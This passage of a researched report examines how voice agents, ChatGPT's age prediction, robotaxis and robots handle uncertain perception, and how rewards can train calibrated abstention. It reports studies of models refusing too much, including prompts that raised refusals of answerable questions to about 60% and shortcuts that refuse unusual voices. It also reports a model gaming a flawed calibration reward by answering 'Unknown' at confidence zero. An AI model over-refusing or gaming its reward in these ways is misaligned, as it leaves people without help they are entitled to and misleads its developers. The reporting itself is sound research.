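Accent alone has weaker protection. British equality law covers ethnic and national origins, so a caller with a Nigerian accent might argue that a voice-only line discriminates indirectly. The provider could reply that the line is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The law probably doesn't cover a broad Yorkshire accent at all. Two patients at the same surgery could therefore have equal trouble with EMMA, one because of an accent and the other because of a stroke, but only the second would have a clear legal claim.

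### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties on accuracy only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to cover, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities.

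None of these duties applies yet. The amendments of July 2026 kept the Act's core requirements but postponed the dates for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include certain biometric systems, decisions about eligibility for essential public services, and triage of emergency patients
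- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. The law requires "appropriate" accuracy, but there is no official standard for how to measure it or for how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

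Many voice agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that only books routine appointments is probably not high-risk, while one that decides which emergency patients doctors see first would be. The Act also excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so unlocking an account by face generally isn't covered.

Transparency duties apply more widely and, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms, generally took effect on 2 August 2026, without the delay given to high-risk systems. They include designing an agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, but not telling a caller that the agent often misunderstands voices like theirs.

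The 2026 amendments make such problems easier to measure. Article 4a lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or no longer need to keep it. A company could rely on this to test its agent on recordings from people who have had strokes. The provision does not require such tests on ordinary systems, and it would be hard to use it to justify guessing every caller's disability in order to route the call.

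### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already estimates, on a large scale, whether each ChatGPT user is under 18, and by default limits what the chatbot will do for those who may be. The estimate is based on behaviour rather than a voice or a face. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use and the age the user stated. Its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (late 2026) adds the general topics a person talks about.

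When the system is unsure or lacks information, OpenAI says, "we default to a safer experience". That experience restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed the under-18s it detects in a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens, which also avoids romantic language and implied feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

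TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system put in teen mode. Neither of OpenAI's two pages gives an error rate for adults as a whole or for any group, so nobody outside the company can tell which adults the system misclassifies most often. The signals it uses suggest that adults may be at greater risk if their accounts are new or if their topics and hours of use resemble a student's.

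Even an accurate system would restrict many adults, because adults outnumber minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults. If OpenAI made the default more cautious, so that the model identified 97% of minors but misclassified 15% of adults, it would restrict 97 minors and 135 adults, so 90 more adults would lose full access in order to restrict seven more minors.

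Whether it is fair to restrict adults to protect children depends on how much the restriction burdens the adults and how much it protects the children. The burden is moderate for most people, because the account stays active and ChatGPT still answers ordinary questions. The protection is less certain. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that testers posing as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, in some cases for an hour, and no alert reached the parent. Some other safeguards worked. The missed alerts weaken the argument for restricting adults, though a teenager may still benefit from the limits on content.

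An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in teen mode can contest the decision, through a better process than most telephone agents offer callers they mishear. The settings page shows whether ChatGPT treats the user as an adult. If a new prediction moves an account into teen mode, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age, so the mistake doesn't recur.

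But the route has weaknesses. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that adults placed in teen mode by mistake would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. By late November, OpenAI's help page said that whether users could verify "varies by account" and that a fault was showing the option to some who couldn't use it. Adults moved into teen mode by a new prediction can still verify at any time, and many of the ineligible accounts may belong to people who don't need to verify. But OpenAI doesn't give the same assurance on that page to adults its system has treated as teenagers from the start.

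Verification by selfie also relies on a second perception system. Software that estimates age from a face is more accurate for some groups than others, so an adult whom the first system misjudged could fail the second as well. An ID avoids this problem for people who have one, but they must reveal more about themselves than adults whom the system judged correctly. When OpenAI announced the plan, it called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

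## What changes when the agent is a robot or a vehicle?

A moving robot or vehicle can't abstain the way a telephone agent can by declining a request, because it has to continue, slow down, steer or stop, and any of these can hurt someone. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second, so it keeps approaching whoever is ahead while its software is still identifying what the camera has picked up.

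### Stopping is also an action

Hard braking can injure the people inside a vehicle, and it endangers anyone following too closely. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reports that hard braking injured test drivers at two robotaxi companies.

A robot or vehicle that stops can block people's way. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes delivery robots from the company Coco that blocked a pavement after several changed route at once. Coco blamed a deployment error, not a perception failure, but robots that stopped because they couldn't identify something would block the pavement in the same way. People who can't step around them, such as wheelchair users, may have to go into the road.

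A two-legged robot can fall on someone if its power is cut. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, therefore recommend mechanical brakes that hold the body up if power fails. They also recommend several responses for when the robot's confidence drops, including slower movement, a protective stop and handing over to a human.

The person at risk may also be a bystander who isn't using the machine. A vehicle can't ask a child behind a parked van to repeat herself, and she can't switch to another way of communicating or complain that it hasn't detected her. Deferring to a remote operator is often too slow, because a car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in the five seconds the operator might need to understand the scene.

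A vehicle that is unsure whether someone is ahead can slow down, much as another agent might ask a question. Slowing down gives the sensors more time and inconveniences the passengers little. Suppose that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, and that slowing down always prevents the collision. The vehicle should then slow down whenever the chance that someone is ahead exceeds 1 in 1,000. But if it waits until only a hard stop will work, a false alarm can injure a passenger, so it needs stronger evidence before it brakes.

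### Where and how fast a vehicle may drive

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that the vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue a trip. Both terms come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International.

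Whether a stop reduces risk depends on where it happens. A vehicle is fairly safe if it stops in a parking bay, but not on a level crossing. A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) should therefore include only places where it can reach a safe place to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies this idea to remotely driven vehicles, which may have to stop without the driver's help if the connection fails.

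A company can turn known perception limits into driving rules as follows:

1. Measure how far away the system reliably detects different kinds of people in different conditions.
2. For each type of road, take the shortest of these distances among the people likely to be there.
3. Calculate the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within that distance.
4. Make that speed the limit for those roads and conditions, or exclude them from the ODD if the speed is too low to be practical.
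5. Monitor conditions during the trip, and slow down or head for a minimal risk condition when they fall outside the ODD.

These rules base the limit on a place and its conditions rather than on an individual. A telephone agent can adapt to a caller after two failed attempts, but a vehicle can't adapt to a child it hasn't detected. Error rates for groups are therefore more useful here than on the telephone. The vehicle can drive slowly near a school because children are likely to be there, without guessing anyone's age, and its passengers are delayed only briefly.

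For step 5, the vehicle can use simple measurements. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) tests pedestrian detection separately in low light, glare, motion blur and dense crowds, and for people who are small, distant or close to a vehicle. For example, the prototype recognises low light from average brightness and the share of dark pixels, both of which a vehicle could calculate as it drives.

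An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. Its weakness is that the vehicle has to notice when it has left those conditions. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a similar problem at Tesla, which US regulators began investigating in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust with the company's driving software engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that sensors need to detect their own loss of quality early enough for the vehicle to stop safely.

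### Which pedestrians detectors miss

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 photographs taken from vehicles in Europe and the United States. They labelled the people by apparent age and sex, and used existing skin-tone labels for the American images. They counted a person as missed if none of the boxes the detector drew overlapped enough with the correct box for that person.

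In the latest version of the paper, the detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults on average. The next table gives the averages by day and night, along with the results for Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors.

| Pedestrians | Average missed, day | Average missed, night | Faster R-CNN, day | Faster R-CNN, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19% | 38% | 5% | 7% |
| Children | 41% | 63% | 25% | 34% |
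| Men | 17% | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| Women | 17% | 37% | 4% | 6% |
| Lighter skin | 27% | 47% | 5% | 9% |
| Darker skin | 27% | 44% | 3% | 4% |

The clearest result is that detectors missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. A more accurate detector doesn't close this gap. Faster R-CNN missed far fewer people of every age than the average detector, but it still missed children about five times as often as adults.

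The difference between men and women was 1.2 percentage points overall and not statistically significant. At night it grew to 3.4 points, and six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men.

Skin tone made almost no difference on average, with a gap of 0.4 points. Three detectors showed a significant gap, but they missed people with lighter skin more often. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* reported a skin-tone disparity of 7.52% from an earlier version of the study, but the latest version doesn't support that figure. All the skin-tone labels come from one American dataset with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, so a modest gap could still exist elsewhere.

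Li and colleagues think detectors miss children mainly because children take up fewer pixels. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors performed clearly worse on children.

These percentages don't apply directly to a robotaxi. The detectors were publicly available research models that processed one photograph at a time, while commercial vehicles process many images a second and often add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The test was also too easy in one respect, because it included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. A child half-hidden by a parked car would have been left out. The night results for children are imprecise too because, judging by the percentages, only 71 of the 591 children appeared in night images.

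Cars already on sale also have trouble detecting pedestrians in the dark. In *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*, Wilson (2025) reports a study's advice against relying solely on a vehicle's automation to detect and avoid pedestrians.

The evidence on wheelchair users is much weaker. *A wheelchair user crossed the street*, by the American disability-rights organisation DREDF, refers to modelling and anecdotes in which automated vehicles sped up instead of stopping for a wheelchair user. It also points out that training data often includes few people with disabilities. This is a good reason to test for a gap, but it doesn't establish whether today's vehicles have one or how large it is.

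Better data is becoming available. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers, and tested seven detectors on the footage. The main result is a ranking, with YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN at the top. The ranking doesn't show whether any detector misses wheelchair users more often than people on foot, but developers can use the public dataset to find out.

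### How a later detection lowers the safe speed

A child whom a detector misses at 40 metres will take up more pixels as the car gets closer, so the detector may still find her, only later. The delay matters because of the distance a car needs to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate this distance in metres as

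*d* = *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*),

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the grip between tyres and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres on a dry road (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on a wet one (*f* = 0.25).

Suppose a system reliably detects a 1.75-metre adult at 40 metres and needs the same height in pixels to detect a child. Apparent height is inversely proportional to distance, so the system will detect a 1.15-metre child only at about 26 metres. Solving the formula for *s* gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time.

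| Reliable detection distance | Top safe speed, dry | Top safe speed, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m (adult) | 40 mph | 26 mph |
| 26 m (child) | 30 mph | 20 mph |
| 12 m (very poor visibility) | 17 mph | 12 mph |

If the company used the 40 mph speed set for adults, the car would still be travelling at about 32 mph when it reached the child, because it would cover 18 of the 26 metres before it began to brake. The safe speed on a road where children may appear is therefore 30 mph in dry weather, even if most pedestrians there are adults. The formula also assumes braking close to the limit of the tyres' grip, so a gentler stop for passengers requires an even lower speed.

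The 12-metre row is based on an experiment by Vassilev and colleagues. They combined the outputs of five detectors as a simulated car approached a stop sign, and required an average confidence of at least 0.75 before the car reached its stopping distance of about 26 metres. In fog, rain and low light, with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average reached 0.75 only 11 to 12 metres from the sign. Detecting a pedestrian late would shorten the time for braking in the same way.

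Detection can also come and go. In a test with a real vehicle at about 10 mph, a person stood partly in front of the sign. Average confidence was high from about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and then recovered. Cancelling braking at the drop would have been dangerous. It is safer to keep braking until there is positive evidence that the way is clear.

### A child outside a school

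In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi without a safety driver hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the robotaxi hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver.

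Waymo's comparison is a reasonable defence of how the car reacted, but it concerns a human in the same situation, and a careful driver might have approached the school more slowly. By the formula above, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 17 mph and 6 metres from 10 mph. When a child runs out from behind an SUV, no detector can make up for approaching too fast. NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby.

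The SUV would have hidden most adults too, so the crash is not evidence that Waymo's system detects children worse than adults. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* notes that federal records include one earlier contact between a Waymo vehicle and a child. Two incidents are too few to estimate any difference in detection, especially without knowing how often the vehicles pass children and adults.

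### When a robot asks which bowl

A household robot usually has its user nearby, so it can ask questions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask by applying conformal prediction to the robot's possible next actions.

In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo handles the request as follows:

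1. A language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability of being right.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off, which the researchers have set using examples with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

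Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.40. Both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that option 0.95, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

The developer chooses a target, such as completing 85% of tasks correctly. With the 400 calibration examples that Ren and colleagues used, the robot has a 99% chance of meeting the target on new tasks. For multi-step tasks, they score each example by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In their tests, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

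A conformal guarantee holds only while new tasks resemble the calibration examples, and only on average. A robot can therefore meet its overall target while failing most tasks for a few users whose speech it often mishears.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot receives accurate help from the person, which it won't if it mishears the answer too. Showing the options as buttons would avoid this problem for anyone who can see and press them.

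KnowNo can also miss an error that occurs before planning starts. For example, a speech recogniser might transcribe "bowl" as "ball" and pass on only that word. If there is one ball on the counter, the language model may give a single option a high probability, and the robot then puts the ball in the microwave without asking. The calibration examples account for such errors only if they include speakers whose words the recogniser gets wrong as often as it will for the robot's actual users.

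### Instructions a robot should not carry out

Without a method such as KnowNo, current models rarely refrain from acting. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, May 2026) introduced RoboAbstention, a test that pairs 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions mention an object that isn't in the image, some could refer to several objects, and others are impossible or contradictory, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it".

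The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. On average, six models abstained 41% of the time when the object was missing but under 3% of the time when the instruction fitted several objects. They tended instead to pick one of the objects and start planning. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made it abstain less, perhaps because it found more ways around the problem.

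Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 18.2% of a sample of 1,000 tasks with the standard prompt, and on 93.6% when the prompt included a policy on abstaining and some examples. This improvement doesn't show that the model can tell good instructions from bad ones, because every instruction in the test calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) presents AbstainEQA, a test that pairs 1,636 questions about indoor scenes that a robot can answer with 1,636 that it can't. For example, a user might ask whether the bathroom floor is wet when the robot hasn't been in the bathroom. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 43% of the unanswerable questions, while humans abstained on 91%.

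In this test, when the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL to abstain if necessary, the share of unanswerable questions it caught rose from 29% to 76%, but its precision (the share of its abstentions that were justified) fell from 77% to 57%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, these figures imply that it abstained on about 58% of the answerable questions, up from about 9%. Its overall accuracy stayed near 60%.

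Wu and colleagues found that a version of the model trained to spot unanswerable questions caught 83% of them, whether it was given the real images or random ones. Its better score therefore came from recognising suspicious wording instead of checking the scene. In Pathak and Krishna's study of a failing robot arm, some models' apparent caution was similarly misleading, since they refused or answered depending on the order of the options.

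Failing to abstain also affects how a robot moves. In tests where the agent had to explore a simulated home, it reached the right place 77% of the time when questions were clear, but 61% when they were ambiguous. With ambiguous questions, it also processed over 40% more camera frames and sometimes gave up early or wandered.

Both tests cover bad instructions and missing evidence, not users whom a robot perceives less accurately than others. The models received every request as text with no transcription errors, so the results give no error rate for users with an accent or a speech impairment. The tested models tended to guess even when the image or wording gave a reason for doubt. A misheard instruction may give no such reason, because it can still be clear and feasible. This suggests that a robot's planning model won't reliably catch its speech recogniser's mistakes, and that a prompt telling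 it to be careful could make it refuse many requests that were heard correctly.

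## How can an agent be trained to limit itself?

Models often guess when they should ask, partly because developers train and test them with scores that reward guessing. A developer can change the reward so that abstaining scores higher than guessing when the model is likely to be wrong. This improves behaviour on average, but it may do little for a small group of speakers whose speech the model perceives poorly. It can also teach a model to refuse people just because they sound unusual.

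### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

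Accuracy scores can rank a less reliable model higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

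They propose the scoring that *Answer or Abstain* also describes: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one, where *t* is the chosen threshold. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

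Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the scoring in the question, so that the same model can answer more or less cautiously depending on the stakes. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had always abstained. Knowing the penalty doesn't help a model much if it overestimates *p*.

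Developers can also use such scores in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

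### Rewarding honest confidence

A telephone agent needs one threshold for opening hours and another for payments, so it helps if the model states a confidence that the operator can compare with either. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a training method for this called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

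*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

With probability *p* the answer is right and the model loses (1 − *q*)². Otherwise it loses *q*². The average reward is therefore

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. For instance, a model that is right 55% of the time averages 0.18 if it always states a confidence of 0.9 and 0.30 if it states 0.55. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

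Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions about short texts. They had removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answers, so the model couldn't reliably answer many of the questions. The calibration error in the next table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

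| Model | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Trained only to be right | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| The same, prompted to analyse its doubts | 62% | 0.34 | 53% | 0.39 |
| Trained only to be right, with confidence from a second model | 63% | 0.07 | 54% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

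RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. That larger error is probably the better guide for callers whose voices are missing from the training data.

Penalizing the squared gap too heavily can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested a version of the reward that counts the squared gap twice. An honest model's expected reward is then 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.4 that is −0.08, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

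A 3-billion-parameter model learned to exploit this. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when trained for correctness alone. Models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the original RLCR weighting, accuracy barely changed. In a voice agent, the same mistake in the reward would make the model stop trying to answer first with the callers it hears worst.

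Even a sound reward may have no effect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train a larger Qwen model with a reward like RLCR's. Over 437 training steps, the model's stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%, though the researchers had tuned the training only lightly. Stated confidence probably barely moved because the model learns only from confidence values it already produces, a limit that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the model never outputs 0.55, training can't reinforce that value, even when it would have received a higher reward.

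*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) says that training a model for accuracy can conflict with training it for calibration. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), RLCR gives a model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee calibration, so developers still have to check it on new data.

### Speech, images and searches

A speech recogniser can abstain on one word and transcribe the rest. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained a small version of Whisper to do this:

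1. They ran the recogniser on training recordings and compared its output with the correct transcripts.
2. They replaced every wrong or missing passage with a placeholder that means "unclear".
3. They trained the recogniser to produce these marked transcripts.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, using a score that rewards right words, penalises errors, and charges less for a placeholder than for an error.

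The penalty for writing a placeholder instead of a word was set by asking 42 people which of two imperfect transcripts seemed more reliable. Their answers implied that a placeholder is about half as bad as a wrong word.

On speech that switches between English and Mandarin, the score rose from −0.11 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Replacing low-confidence words in the original transcript raised the score only to −0.07. Much of the gain came from better recognition, since the share of correctly transcribed words rose from 59% to 74%. In heavy noise the score improved by 0.27, compared with 0.02 in clean audio.

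But the scoring is too lenient for risky details. A right word adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and a placeholder subtracts about 0.5. Writing a word with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so the recogniser does best by writing any word with more than about a 25% chance of being right. Even if placeholders subtracted nothing, the threshold would be only 50%. A recogniser trained this way should not decide alone whether it has heard the name of a medicine.

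For images, *HumblePRM* (2026) compares rewarding only a model's final answer with rewarding each step of its reasoning. An abstention counted only if the model declined to answer and gave insufficient visual evidence as the reason. On ambiguous cases, the model did this 49% of the time before training, 48% after training with rewards for the final answer, and 62% after training with rewards for each step. A model that misread the image gets the same final-answer reward as one that noticed the ambiguity and answered anyway, while step-by-step rewards can distinguish between them.

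*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a small text model for abstaining and for correctly identifying what information is missing. A voice agent also needs to identify what is missing so that it can ask about one detail instead of the whole request.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information. The developers first estimate how likely the model is to answer each question correctly, then give it a larger reward for refusing questions it usually gets wrong. They adjust the reward during training if the model starts to refuse too much or too little. If this method were applied to speech without changes, it would reward the agent most for refusing the people it mishears most.

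### Why a small group hardly affects the reward

These experiments mostly varied the questions, images or noise rather than the speaker's accent or disability. We therefore have to infer from how the rewards work whether such training would correct errors that depend on the person.

Suppose again that an agent is right 90% of the time for the 900 callers in group A and 55% of the time for the 100 callers in group B. If it states a confidence of 0.865 for everyone, it is calibrated on average and receives an RLCR reward of 0.748 per call. If it learns to state 0.9 for group A and 0.55 for group B, the reward rises to 0.759. This small gain competes with everything else that affects the reward, such as getting a few more of group A's requests right. If group B had only 10 callers out of 1,000, the gain would be about 0.001, and if the training data contained none of them, there would be no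 gain.

Developers can use recordings from group B to train the recogniser on that group's speech and the confidence score on the recogniser's errors. The recordings should contain the details that cause trouble, such as postcodes and surnames in spontaneous speech. More data doesn't always help. In *PAREDA*, a large recogniser got worse at Australian speech after training on it. Developers can also create variants of existing recordings. Lin and colleagues describe a method that pairs each sentence with noisy, altered and synthetic versions, so that differences in pronunciation affect the model's internal representation less.

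**Group-weighted training.** Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, so a group's influence depends on its size. Developers can give a small group more weight or, as in the worst-group training that Jones and colleagues used, adjust the weights automatically. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which adapts worst-group training to speech recognition, sets out the usual objective. If *L_g* is the loss for group *g* and *z_g* its weight, training looks for the model that achieves

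min over models of max over *z* of Σ *z_g L_g*,

where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. In each round, the software raises the weights of groups with high losses and then improves the model on the weighted total.

Suppose a change to the model would reduce group B's error rate from 45% to 35% but raise group A's from 10% to 12%. The average error would rise from 13.5% to 14.3%, so ordinary training would reject the change. Worst-group training would accept it because the highest error rate would fall.

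The weights can favor one group too much, such as a group whose recordings are too poor for training to help. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) therefore adds a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal. Equal weights would still give group B half of the influence, although it makes only a tenth of the calls.

If the loss in worst-group training includes the squared gap between confidence and outcome, the software will keep raising group B's weight even after its confidence is right. When confidence equals a group's accuracy *p*, the squared gap still averages *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group avoids this problem. The loss must also penalize abstaining, or the model can reduce the loss for the worst-served group to zero by abstaining for everyone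 in it.

**Adaptation to one user.** A person who uses the same agent often could read out some prompts or confirm past transcripts, and the developer could adjust the recogniser or its confidence for that voice. This avoids guessing which group the person belongs to, but a few examples give only a rough estimate. If 11 of 20 transcripts are right, the measured accuracy is 55%, give or take about 22 points. The developer would therefore do better to start from other callers' results and shift gradually towards the person's own. As with saved corrections, the person should have to agree first.

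A reward can also include a penalty for the effort each question requires of the person. Suppose a right action scores 1, a wrong one scores −3 and declining scores 0. For a caller in group B, acting on a transcript that is 55% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.8. Suppose also that a spoken question has an effort penalty of 0.2 and resolves the uncertainty 40% of the time, and that the agent declines when it doesn't. Asking then has an expected score of 0.2. A keypad that works 90% of the time with the same penalty has an expected score of 0.7, so the model would learn to switch to the keypad.

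For someone with a severe stammer, the spoken question might carry a penalty of 0.6 and have a net value of −0.2. An agent with no keypad would then learn to refuse the request. The reward therefore has to penalize refusals that leave people without help, as well as questions. The penalty for a question could also rise with the number the same person has already answered.

### Learning to refuse unusual voices

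The most serious risk is that the model learns a shortcut. Suppose a developer trains it on 1,000 recordings of familiar voices, 10% of which are unclear, and 1,000 recordings of unfamiliar voices, 80% of which are unclear. A model that acts on every familiar voice and questions every unfamiliar one is right in 1,700 of the 2,000 cases, or 85%, without ever judging whether it heard the words. But it questions all 200 clear requests in unfamiliar voices and acts on all 100 unclear requests in familiar ones.

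The model Wu and colleagues trained took a similar shortcut by judging questions from their wording instead of the images. A model can therefore abstain correctly at a high rate without using the evidence.

Even without training, a prompt can easily make a model refuse too much. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, asked the audio model Qwen2-Audio questions about spoken passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. In a test with synthetic voices, the model made up an answer to 92.5% of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt told it to say so if the audio didn't provide the information, this fell to 17.5%, but the share of answerable questions it refused rose from 6.7% to 61.7%.

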